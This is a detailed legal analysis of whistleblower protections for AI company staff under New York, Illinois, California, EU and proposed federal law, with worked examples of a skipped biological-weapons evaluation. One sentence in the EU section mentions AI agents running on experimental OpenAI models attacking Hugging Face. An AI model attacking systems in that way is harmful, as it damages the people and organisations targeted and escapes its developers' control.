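Unlike California's law, New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers in the amended text published by the New York State Senate, so employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. METR's summary lists much the same obligations under both states' laws, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought the two laws closer together.

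New York's general whistleblower law may protect AI workers better than SB 53 does. According to San Francisco Public Press, it covers employees who report something they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". SB 53 uses almost the same words but adds that the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. New York's law doesn't require that, so it sets no minimum number of victims and doesn't limit the ways the harm could come about. A tester who found that a model could help someone build conventional explosives might well be protected there. Since 2022 the law has also covered former employees and many independent contractors. When the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, it will create specific duties whose violation New York workers can report.

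Illinois has a broad general whistleblower law and a narrow one for AI. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's Whistleblower Act protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, adds provisions that closely resemble SB 53's and define a covered employee the same way. It will also let covered employees report to the state's emergency management agency.

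The Illinois act gives an employee fewer tools in court than SB 53 does. Its whistleblower section does not include California's burden of proof, temporary orders or legal fees, and individuals can't sue under the act. An employee who suffered retaliation would probably have to sue under the general Whistleblower Act, which the legislature amended at the same time to protect good-faith disclosures of violations of the AI act. METR points out that the amendment doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so it might protect someone who went to the press. If courts agree, Illinois will protect disclosures to the press, which neither California statute does.

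According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state's whistleblower provisions take effect in January 2027, a year before large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. During 2027, an Illinois employee who sees a company break its framework won't be able to report it as a violation of the state's framework rule. But the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk isn't delayed, so the employee could report a misleading claim about the company's safety tests.

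### Trade secrets and silencing contracts

A report that the law protects from retaliation may still contain the company's trade secrets. Disclosing them without permission is illegal under state and federal law, and the company can sue. Since 2016, however, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from civil and criminal liability if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer can therefore send test records to the attorney general to show that a company broke its framework, but the act offers no immunity for posting them online.

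This immunity requires a suspected violation of law, but SB 53 and the general whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois also protect warnings about dangers that may be legal. A California biologist who sends confidential results to the attorney general to show that a lawful release could cause a catastrophe is protected from retaliation but may not be immune from a trade-secret claim. A court might treat the company's lawsuit as retaliation, but few employees would want to be the first to test that argument.

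If the salesperson attaches confidential test results to a report of a broken framework, federal law may prevent the company from winning damages over the disclosure, but the company could still argue that section 1102.5's trade-secret exception allows it to fire the salesperson. SB 53's whistleblower provisions have no such exception, which is one reason it helps to be a covered employee even when reporting a plain violation. Employees can reduce the risk by describing what happened and leaving the documents for investigators to demand. METR also advises people to consult a lawyer first, and notes that many offer free consultations.

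Contracts can also keep employees from reporting. American courts usually enforce agreements that competent adults have signed, including broad nondisclosure agreements. They sometimes refuse to enforce one that would silence a legitimate whistleblower, but the Institute for Law & AI observes that a contract can deter people even if a judge might later strike it down. Section 1102.5 forbids a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting violations. SB 53 also forbids such contracts, but only for covered employees.

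SB 53 would therefore forbid OpenAI's old exit agreement only in part. The company couldn't use it to stop a covered employee from reporting to the authorities, and cancelling that person's equity because of a report would probably count as retaliation. But SB 53 doesn't forbid a company from asking staff to promise never to criticise it publicly, and it's unclear whether someone remains a covered employee after leaving. A departing employee could still have to choose, much as Daniel Kokotajlo did, between keeping their equity and being free to criticise the company.

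Securities law offers broader protection against contracts that silence people, but it covers a narrower subject. An SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a nondisclosure agreement. Whistleblowers relied on securities rules in their 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts, although OpenAI was a private company. The rule ensures that employees can tell the SEC if a company misleads investors, but it doesn't give them a way to report a skipped safety test unrelated to misleading investors.

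### What changes when an AI company sells shares to the public

When an AI company goes public, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects its employees if they report suspected fraud on shareholders. Unlike SB 53, the act plainly covers reports to members of Congress, and Luskin notes that its remedies include reinstatement, back pay with interest and compensation for other losses. The act applies nationwide. Because the Supreme Court extended it to contractors' employees, it could also protect some outside testers whom SB 53 excludes.

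The employee has to connect the safety problem to the company's dealings with investors. Suppose a prospectus states that the company completes every danger test in its framework before each release. A tester who knows this is false may have found a fraud on shareholders, provided the statement would matter to a reasonable investor. That condition may be easy to meet if a disaster, lawsuit or state ban could threaten the company's business. The tester has a much weaker case if the company has told investors nothing specific about its tests, or has only warned them that its safeguards might fail.

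Going public therefore gives employees more public statements to compare with what they see at work, but the company's lawyers also have a reason to make those statements cautious. Employees of private AI companies already have some protection if they tell the SEC that their employer deceived its investors, because the Dodd-Frank Act covers private companies too. Luskin points out that the act doesn't require a minimum amount of damage for an employee to be protected.

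### One skipped evaluation under different laws

Suppose a tester finds that a large private developer released a model without running a biological-weapons evaluation it had promised in its published framework. In December 2026, the tester reports this to the attorney general of the state where they work. The table shows how protection varies with the person's job and state. In the last column, the company has instead followed its framework and broken no law, but the person still believes the model is dangerous.

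| Who makes the report | The company broke its framework | The model is dangerous but the company broke no law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tester employed in California | Section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect the report | SB 53 protects it if the danger is catastrophic |
| Salesperson employed in California | Section 1102.5 protects it | No whistleblower statute clearly protects it; a wrongful-dismissal claim might succeed |
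| Freelance tester in California | Probably no protection | Probably no protection |
| Safety tester employed in New York | The general law protects it if the skipped test creates a substantial and specific danger | The general law protects it if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Safety tester employed in Illinois | The general law protects it on the same condition | The general law protects it on the same condition |

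The freelance tester might have stronger protection if a staffing agency supplied them to the developer, because section 1102.5 also applies to some companies that use workers from a labour contractor.

The size of the danger matters only for some of these reports. If a company skips an evaluation that its framework requires, a California employee who reports this is protected even if the evaluation would probably have found nothing. If the company broke no law, a safety tester's warning that the model could help someone kill 40 people with a biological weapon falls below SB 53's threshold, unless property damage could exceed $1 billion. California's statutes therefore protect a report of a harmless breach more reliably than a warning about 40 deaths. New York and Illinois have no numerical threshold, so a tester there could report the same danger with protection if it was substantial and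 specific.

Protection also depends on where the company made its promise. If the company had promised the evaluation only in a speech, skipping it would not break SB 53's framework rule. The California tester would then need to show a false statement about catastrophic risk, a violation of some other law, or a danger large enough to meet SB 53's test. Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 would protect any of the Californians in the table if they went to a newspaper instead.

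### The federal attempt to override state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to prevent "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The order directed the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations, and threatened to withhold money for high-speed internet from states that didn't comply, San Francisco Public Press reported. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs courts or Congress to override those laws, or states to give way. States kept legislating. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to Capitol News Illinois. In October 2026, after California finished another round of AI bills, WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described a "growing tension at the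 heart of U.S. AI governance".

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Luskin objects that lawful government activity can still be deadly, and cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

A federal law that overrode SB 53 could also weaken section 1102.5. That section applies to every industry and would probably survive, but it protects reports of violations of law. If California could no longer require companies to follow their frameworks, breaking one might not violate any law, and a salesperson who reported it could lose protection along with the safety tester. Employees in New York and Illinois would lose less, because those states' general whistleblower laws protect warnings about serious danger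 even without state AI rules.

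## What do European law and the bills in Congress add?

OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers also have to follow European rules when they offer their most capable models in the EU. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of those rules, sometimes when they go to the press. But this law does little for an engineer in San Francisco with an American contract. A bill in Congress would protect that engineer, though it would not cover many reports of broken safety commitments.

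### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, such as product safety, public health and data protection. It sets a minimum standard, which each country implements through its own law.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. It took effect on 2 August 2026. Until then, the European Commission held that the Directive did not automatically cover reports about the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that it already did, because the AI Act is a product safety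 law. That disagreement now matters only to people who reported something before Article 87 took effect.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. In their guide to how the two laws fit together, Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. A report of a skipped biological-weapons evaluation would probably qualify too, because evaluations are part of the same duties.

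The Directive covers far more people than California's SB 53. Anyone who learns of a breach through work can qualify, so a salesperson has the same protection as a safety tester. It also covers contractors and their staff, board members, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former workers.

The Directive protects employees who report a breach that hasn't happened yet if it is "very likely to occur". A tester who hears that managers plan to skip an evaluation before a launch can therefore speak up while there is still time to run the evaluation. The Directive also protects reports of attempts to conceal a breach, and of conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. In every case, the person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true.

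The Directive does not protect warnings about a danger that EU law permits, whereas SB 53 does if the danger is catastrophic and the employee's job is covered. This limit could matter most for models used only inside a company. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether someone who reported a risk arising solely from internal use would be protected. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental OpenAI models, so an employee who warned a European regulator about a similar model might have no protection.

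Where the Directive applies, it makes retaliation easier to prove than American law does. The employee has to show only that they made a report and then suffered a detriment, such as dismissal. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds. An American employee usually has to show first that the report contributed to the punishment. A European employer with good evidence of the employee's misconduct can still win, but it can't win just because the employee has no access to its internal messages.

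National laws must provide full compensation and access to temporary relief while a case is under way. They must also penalise employers that retaliate or bring vexatious lawsuits, as well as people who knowingly report false information. No contract can waive these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not legally stop a departing employee in Europe from making a protected report.

### When the Directive protects going public

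The Directive sometimes protects employees who take their information to the press or publish it themselves. Ganz and Koch call such protection unprecedented in the United States, although Illinois's new law may offer some.

Article 15 of the Directive lets employees go public if they have reported the breach to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. An unanswered internal report is not enough, although Koivula and Koch's guide suggests it is.

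An employee may skip these steps if they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. They may also skip them if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, as could happen if someone might destroy the evidence or if the authority is involved in the breach.

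A three-month wait is useless to the tester who hears on Monday about Friday's launch. The tester could argue that the damage would be irreversible, since nobody can reliably recall a model once its weights are public or undo an attack it helped carry out. But a court would decide only afterwards whether the tester's belief was reasonable. Koivula and Koch add that member states have implemented this part of the Directive differently, often with restrictions that make it a last resort.

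Under the Directive, a person who reports or publishes a trade secret is not liable if they reasonably believed that this was necessary to expose the breach. A tester could probably publish the fact that managers cancelled an evaluation, and perhaps the email cancelling it. Publishing the evaluation's questions about how to make a pathogen would be much harder to justify. The Directive does not excuse a separate crime committed to obtain the information, such as hacking, and it does not change the rules on classified information.

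Someone who privately tells an outside safety group about a breach probably has no more protection in Europe than in California, because they have not reported it to their employer or an authority or made it public.

### Staff who work outside Europe

Coverage under the Directive does not depend on an employee's citizenship. According to Koivula and Koch, it protects people who work in the EU, even on a foreign contract, and people who work elsewhere if EU law governs their contract. METR describes the rule more narrowly, as protecting employees whose contracts fall under EU law. On either account, the Directive does not cover an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract.

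That engineer can still write to the EU's AI Office, which has an anonymous reporting tool (European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*), but must rely on American law for protection from retaliation. AIWI suggests that the engineer might qualify under the SEC's rules if the information also shows that the company misled its shareholders. This would require a separate procedure.

California's SB 53 doesn't protect reports to foreign authorities, and it is unclear whether section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, does. The engineer would have a stronger claim to protection after sending the same facts to California's attorney general.

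### What the Code of Practice promises

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains one way to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta has declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

METR explains that the signatories committed to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by not retaliating against employees who tell the authorities about systemic risks. These are risks from weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The signatories also promised to tell their workers about their whistleblower protection policy every year.

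This promise may help some people whom the Directive leaves out. It covers information about risk, whether or not anyone has broken a law, and METR mentions no exception for staff outside Europe. A Californian who lost their job after warning the AI Office might therefore be able to argue that the company had broken its promise. But the Code is an agreement about how companies satisfy a regulator, so the employee would probably need the AI Office to act on that argument.

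Signatories must also write a safety framework, follow it and share it with the AI Office. The Code encourages them to explain the framework clearly to their staff but doesn't require it. An engineer who has never seen the framework may not realise that a cancelled test violates it.

### Europe's review of the Directive

All member states have now passed laws to carry out the Directive, but their quality varies. The Commission's assessment in July 2024 found shortcomings in several critical areas, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*. Koivula and Koch say the shortcomings include the range of breaches that people can report and the measures against retaliation. They also expect some countries to be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. A worker in one of those countries might have to argue over whether the protection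 applies.

The Commission spent much of 2026 evaluating the Directive and took public comments from January to April. The Whistleblowing International Network expected the final report by the end of the year, about a year after the Directive's deadline. Many of those consulted want the law to cover more. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* warns that protecting reports in only some areas of EU law may leave people unsure of their rights. But revising the Directive could also weaken it, and Nowers and Terracol (2026) call revision an "ugly risk" in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*.

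### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The US *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would be the first federal whistleblower law written for people who work on AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, and members of the House introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460. More than 20 public interest organisations urged Congress to pass the bill that June, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. A year after the bill's introduction, BillTrack50 listed seven Senate sponsors but no action since the Senate referred it to committee on the day it was introduced.

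The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It sets no minimum for company revenue or model size. It would give some protection to the freelance tester in California who probably has none under state law, and to a hospital employee who reports a dangerous diagnostic system. Its definition of AI excludes common products in which AI is only a component, such as word processors.

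Three kinds of information would qualify:

- a violation of federal law that involves the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.

Congress has used the "substantial and specific danger" test for decades in the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not read the test as requiring a catastrophe. A tester might therefore be able to report that a model could help someone kill 40 people with a biological weapon, or build conventional explosives, even though both cases could fall outside SB 53.

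The clause on security lapses doesn't require any particular amount of harm. It seems to cover the security problems that Leopold Aschenbrenner described in his memo about OpenAI. But he sent the memo to board members, and the bill protects internal reports only to a supervisor or to someone "working for the employer" whom the employee reasonably believes can deal with the problem. It is unclear whether an outside director counts as "working for the employer."

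The bill would protect employees who report outside the company to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the US attorney general or any member of Congress, but not those who report to journalists. SB 53 doesn't clearly cover reports to members of Congress.

Employees would need to reasonably believe that what they reported was a violation or a security lapse. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes this as a requirement to act in good faith, but the bill's standard is somewhat stricter, since a sincere belief can still be unreasonable.

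An employee would first have to show that the report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. The employer would then face the same burden of proof as under SB 53. Aschenbrenner would easily pass the first stage if the memo was a protected disclosure and he could prove his disputed claim that OpenAI fired him over it.

The employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The employee would have to sue within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the key facts, with a maximum of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read the deadline as the later of the first two dates, and the ten-year maximum would make little sense otherwise.

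These limits may not apply to the first step, filing a complaint with the department. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from a law for aviation workers, which allows only 90 days to file. Unless a court decided that the longer limits applied, an employee who waited a year could lose the right to sue.

An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The doubling would be worth less if a court left out equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which equity makes up 44% to 57% of the median Anthropic engineer's $557,000 a year. Twice a year's total pay would be about $1.1 million, but twice the cash portion would be only about $480,000 to $620,000, roughly the total pay the engineer lost that year. Courts have not settled how to treat equity an employee has yet to earn,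 so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention it explicitly.

No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into private arbitration before seeking relief. A public case could reveal documents that help officials and other employees see what happened.

### The dispute over "appropriately respond"

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to delete the words about a failure "to appropriately respond", which they say no other federal whistleblower law contains. They mainly object that an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so courts might need years to define one. Meanwhile, an employer could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection.

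The objection is sound but somewhat overstated, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. Legislators may also have included the phrase to avoid protecting an employee who told Congress about every dangerous ability the company had found and fixed. Safety teams look for such abilities all the time, and the public would want companies to fix the ones they find.

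However, the wording might protect an employee's second warning about a danger but not the first. When the employee first tells a manager, the company has often had no chance to respond, so it can't yet have failed to do so. Leaving the first warning unprotected would discourage internal reports that could prevent harm, such as the reported warning about weak monitoring at OpenAI. Deleting the phrase would solve this, and the test would still require the danger to be substantial and specific.

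### Violations of state law

The bill's most serious weakness for enforcing safety commitments is that the only legal violations it covers are federal ones. A company that skips an evaluation promised in its framework may break a state law such as SB 53 without breaking a federal one. The bill would still protect an employee who reported a dangerous model, or a false statement that broke federal law, but not one who reported only the broken promise.

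Employees in California can rely on section 1102.5 if the bill doesn't cover their report, but the freelance tester can't. The bill would protect the tester's warning about a substantial danger, but not a report saying only that the company broke its framework.

Gitau and colleagues suggest adding violations of state AI laws and naming state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of reports. The current text refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying a federal one, so a state attorney general may already qualify, but employees shouldn't have to guess. Gitau and colleagues concede that protecting reports about state law under a federal law creates legal complications, but they point out that the law for federal employees already protects reports of a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation". The proposal may also face political resistance, since the Trump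 administration is trying to overturn state AI rules.

### No fines for companies

The bill would require a company to compensate an employee it had punished, but would not fine the company. Gitau and colleagues argue that a payout of about $600,000 means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock for its staff. They propose fines of up to $10,000 for individuals and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for companies, so a company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation.

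They also propose up to a year in prison for a person who deliberately retaliates, and up to five years in aggravated cases. Managers would face this penalty personally, whereas the company normally pays any damages. The argument against criminal penalties is that the causes of a dismissal are often disputed. A manager who honestly believed that an employee had leaked secrets might face a criminal investigation, and some managers might avoid disciplining anyone who had ever raised a concern. The proposal limits this risk by requiring proof that the manager acted knowingly, willfully and with intent to retaliate.

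Fines for retaliation would not punish the conduct the employee reported. The bill would protect someone who revealed that a company had ignored a danger, but it would not make ignoring the danger illegal. Unless some other law applied, the official who received the report could do little more than publicise it or ask the company to change its behaviour.

### Outside evaluators

Researchers at independent organisations often test models before release, and some will have lasting access inside AI companies. They may notice that a company reported results selectively, or released a model despite alarming results. Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill would not protect these researchers from the company they were evaluating. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, but the researchers work for their own organisation, which often partners with the developer without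 being paid by it.

Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit evaluator tells a federal agency that a developer hid a test result. The bill would appear to stop the nonprofit, as the employer, from firing the researcher. But it would not stop the developer from ending the partnership or cutting off the researcher's access. Because losing access could severely limit the nonprofit's work, its managers would also have a reason to discourage the report.

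Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any company that can influence an evaluator's work through a contract, and let evaluators go straight to court if a complaint to the Department of Labor didn't suit their case. They cite a federal law that protects employees of government contractors and the extension of Sarbanes-Oxley to contractors' staff.

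The Directive already closes most of this gap in Europe. It covers information about another organisation a person deals with through work. It also protects the organisation the person works for, and counts cancelling a contract as retaliation. An evaluator in Paris who reports a breach of the AI Act therefore has protection that one in San Francisco would lack even if Congress passed the bill.

Developers might respond to stronger protection by letting in fewer evaluators or showing them less, which is a real drawback as long as access is voluntary. But the proposal wouldn't entitle evaluators to share one company's secrets with another, and a developer that wants outsiders to vouch for its safety can't easily object to them telling a regulator the truth.

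### Trade secrets, security and public disclosure

Companies have a stronger objection to the proposal that the bill protect public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect it when other routes had failed or seemed futile, or when the employee reasonably believed there was an imminent and serious danger, but they would exclude classified information. They argue that an employee who has exhausted the official channels must otherwise stay silent or lose all protection. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation.

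A regulator can keep a company's secrets, but nobody can withdraw information once it is on the internet. An employee who published details of a security flaw to force a company to fix it might help a thief exploit it first. An employee might also misjudge how urgent a danger is. The Directive lets people reveal only what they reasonably believe is necessary to expose the breach. The proposed wording has no such limit, so if Congress adopted the proposal, it would make sense to add one.

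Trade secret law could cause difficulties even for people who report to the government. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and the existing federal immunity for sharing trade secrets with officials doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. If an employee sent confidential test results to a regulator to prove such a danger, the employer might argue that the act wasn't lawful. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to every report that the bill protects.

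### The defence bill and other proposals

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a bill it has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also say the amendment improves on the earlier text by covering contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

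Filing an amendment doesn't guarantee a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for 23 June shows that the Senate ordered a series of other amendments to the defence bill "to lie on the table", where they stay until someone calls them up. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so the whistleblower amendment had not become law, and it was unclear whether the final version would include it.

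A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues give it some credit for meeting basic standards, such as protecting reports based on a reasonable belief, whether made inside or outside the company. But they consider Grassley's bill the strongest federal proposal. The SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills of late 2026 would set rules on testing and licensing. If Congress passed such rules alongside Grassley's bill, employees could report breaches of them as violations of federal law, which would partly make up for the exclusion of state law.

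### How the three laws compare

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not enacted | Covers the AI Act since 2 August 2026, through national laws |
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors in any job | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors' staff, job applicants and former workers |
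| What they can report | Violations of SB 53; specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Violations of federal law involving AI; failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could expose advanced AI to theft | Actual or very likely breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws; attempts to conceal them |
| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and other covered employees who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, the US attorney general, members of Congress, managers, and colleagues who can act | The employer or the authorities; the public under certain conditions |
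| Remedy for retaliation | Temporary court orders, legal fees, and remedies under other California laws | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs | Full compensation and temporary relief under national law; penalties for the employer |

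## What keeps employees silent even where the law protects them?

A safety tester in California who tells the attorney general about a skipped evaluation has strong legal protection. But the company could still fire the tester illegally. The tester would then have a claim for compensation, which may take years to win and may not cover everything the tester lost. An employee who weighs these risks could reasonably decide to stay quiet.

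### What an engineer stands to lose

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put equity at roughly $245,000 to $317,000 of the median Anthropic engineer's $557,000 annual pay, before any rise in its value. Senior staff can have more at stake. InterviewPal's *Anthropic Software Engineer Salaries* lists about $426,000 of stock a year for a lead engineer, also based on self-reported figures.

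Companies usually hand over equity in instalments, a process called vesting. An engineer who loses the job normally loses the instalments still to come. If two years of instalments remain, worth $490,000 to $635,000 at the original price, and the company's value has since tripled, the engineer gives up about $1.5 million to $1.9 million.

A retaliation claim might recover some of the loss. If L is the loss, R is the award and w is the chance of winning, a fired engineer ends up worse off by an average of

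L − wR

The table shows the case of an engineer who spends a year out of work before finding an equally good job, so L is $557,000, and who has an assumed one-in-three chance of winning. It leaves out legal costs, any damages for distress and growth in the equity.

| What a successful claim pays | Award | Average net loss | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cash pay only | $240,000 to $312,000 | $453,000 to $477,000 | Impossible |
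| All lost pay, including equity | $557,000 | $371,000 | 100% |
| Double the lost cash pay | $479,000 to $624,000 | $349,000 to $397,000 | 89% at best |
| Double all lost pay | $1.1 million | $186,000 | 50% |

The first two rows roughly correspond to current California law, and the last two to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal bill that would double back pay. A claim that only repays the engineer's losses can't make up for the risk of losing the case. Even under the federal bill, with equity included, the engineer needs a 50% chance of winning to break even.

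The one-in-three chance is only an illustration, since SB 53 is too new to have a track record. But it isn't obviously too pessimistic. The Department of Labor dismissed many early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, though some because of a gap in the law that Congress has since closed.

The engineer also needs an income while waiting for a ruling. In Devin Kim's case against xAI, no ruling had become public by early December, 15 months after the dismissal. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to let judges reinstate employees while a case continues, as SB 53 does.

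Awards could make employees more willing to report, because they pay for the information and don't depend on what the whistleblower lost. But the federal bill offers none. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Congress usually creates awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it hasn't done for AI. AI employees can already seek an award from the SEC, but only for information about a breach of securities law.

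Free legal help is easier to get. AIWI offers defence grants and connects employees with lawyers, some of whom work for free. This help can let an unemployed engineer bring a claim they couldn't otherwise afford, but the grants won't replace $1.5 million in lost shares.

### Why a court might not count the equity

Vested equity belongs to the employee, so a court would probably order a company to return it. Unvested equity is harder to recover because the employee hadn't yet earned it. Gitau and colleagues say that courts have sometimes let employees recover equity as damages, but have also called such losses speculative and dependent on the facts of each case. To value the loss, a judge has to guess how long the employee would have stayed and what the shares would have been worth, which is harder at a private company because its shares have no market price.

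A statute's wording can also affect whether employees recover lost equity. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a court held that stock options are not "wages". Employees might still recover the options' value in some other way, but where a statute promises only back pay, an employer could cite the case to argue that options aren't covered. OpenAI has complicated this further by paying some staff in profit participation units, which give them a right to share in profits, instead of ordinary stock.

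Gitau and colleagues suggest naming equity in the federal bill and accelerating vesting, so that a successful whistleblower would receive future instalments early. Accelerated vesting would cover most of the financial loss, but only for employees who win.

Employees who have already earned their equity may still depend on the company to turn it into money. Sayidali and colleagues point out that staff at private AI companies often have to wait for a tender offer, a sale of shares that the company organises. A company can use this control to pressure people into signing broad nondisclosure agreements. Sayidali and colleagues want the law to list taking back equity as a form of retaliation. That would cover the loss Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, but it might not help someone whom a company leaves out of the next tender offer.

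### Visas and a small job market

Many people at American AI companies are foreign citizens whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer, most commonly through an H-1B visa. Being fired can mean uprooting a family and losing years of progress towards permanent residency. Ganz and Koch add that having to leave the country makes it harder to pursue a retaliation claim.

The federal bill doesn't mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues would treat the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation if the company did it in response to a report. They would also let the employee stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. The employee would need documentary evidence of the report and of what the employer did next, but wouldn't have to win the case first. Permission to stay should come before the ruling, since a visa granted after a three-year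 case would arrive too late for most people. The proposal would require the Department of Homeland Security to cooperate, and Congress hasn't adopted it.

Citizens have fewer immediate worries, but only a handful of companies build the strongest models, and an engineer who has fallen out with one may find the others wary of hiring them. The federal bill would forbid blacklisting, but an applicant can rarely prove why a company didn't call back.

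The evidence on whether speaking out harms careers is mixed. Two signatories of the Right to Warn letter moved to Anthropic. Another signatory, Jacob Hilton, also a former OpenAI employee, runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, according to AIWI. Skilled engineers are in demand, and one who finds an equally good job within three months loses only about $139,000 in pay, plus any growth in the value of unvested shares. But the letter's signatories made general criticisms, and someone whose employer accuses them of leaking secrets may have a harder time finding work because other companies also have secrets to protect.

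Employees are somewhat safer when they speak out in large groups. In July 2026, a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a public letter asking the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). A company can't easily fire that many people. But asking for regulation is much less risky than accusing an employer of skipping a test that perhaps five people know about.

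### Contracts employees don't understand

Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. The report found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

Employees have reason to be cautious. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes how Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, from promoting her critical book about the company. Different rules apply to reports made to a regulator, but an engineer who reads the headlines may not know that.

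OpenAI's policy on raising concerns shows how hard it can be for employees to tell what the law protects. OpenAI (2026) forbids staff to reveal trade secrets, except in a protected disclosure, and counts it as misconduct to take documents outside its computer systems "unless protected by law". Both exceptions are proper, and a company has to protect its secrets. But a tester who wants to keep a copy of an email cancelling an evaluation must first work out whether the law protects this, and a wrong guess could give the company a legitimate reason to dismiss them.

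The SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers addresses this problem by penalising companies for writing contracts that impede reporting, even if they never use them. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of such cases in the 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. They want the same rule for AI, because the current federal bill would make these agreements unenforceable but would not penalise companies for writing them. The rule would probably make contracts clearer, although they acknowledge that companies subject to the SEC's rule keep writing unenforceable ones.

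For now, the best remedy is to consult a lawyer. Federal trade-secret law lets employees show a lawyer confidential material in order to report a suspected violation, so a tester can get an answer about the email without breaking the rules.

### "Merely doing their job"

Safety testers' job is to find and report problems, so an employer can argue that a tester who warned a manager was "merely doing their job" and that whistleblower law doesn't apply. Ganz and Koch say that states don't consistently protect this kind of report, known as duty speech. California's general whistleblower law does protect it.

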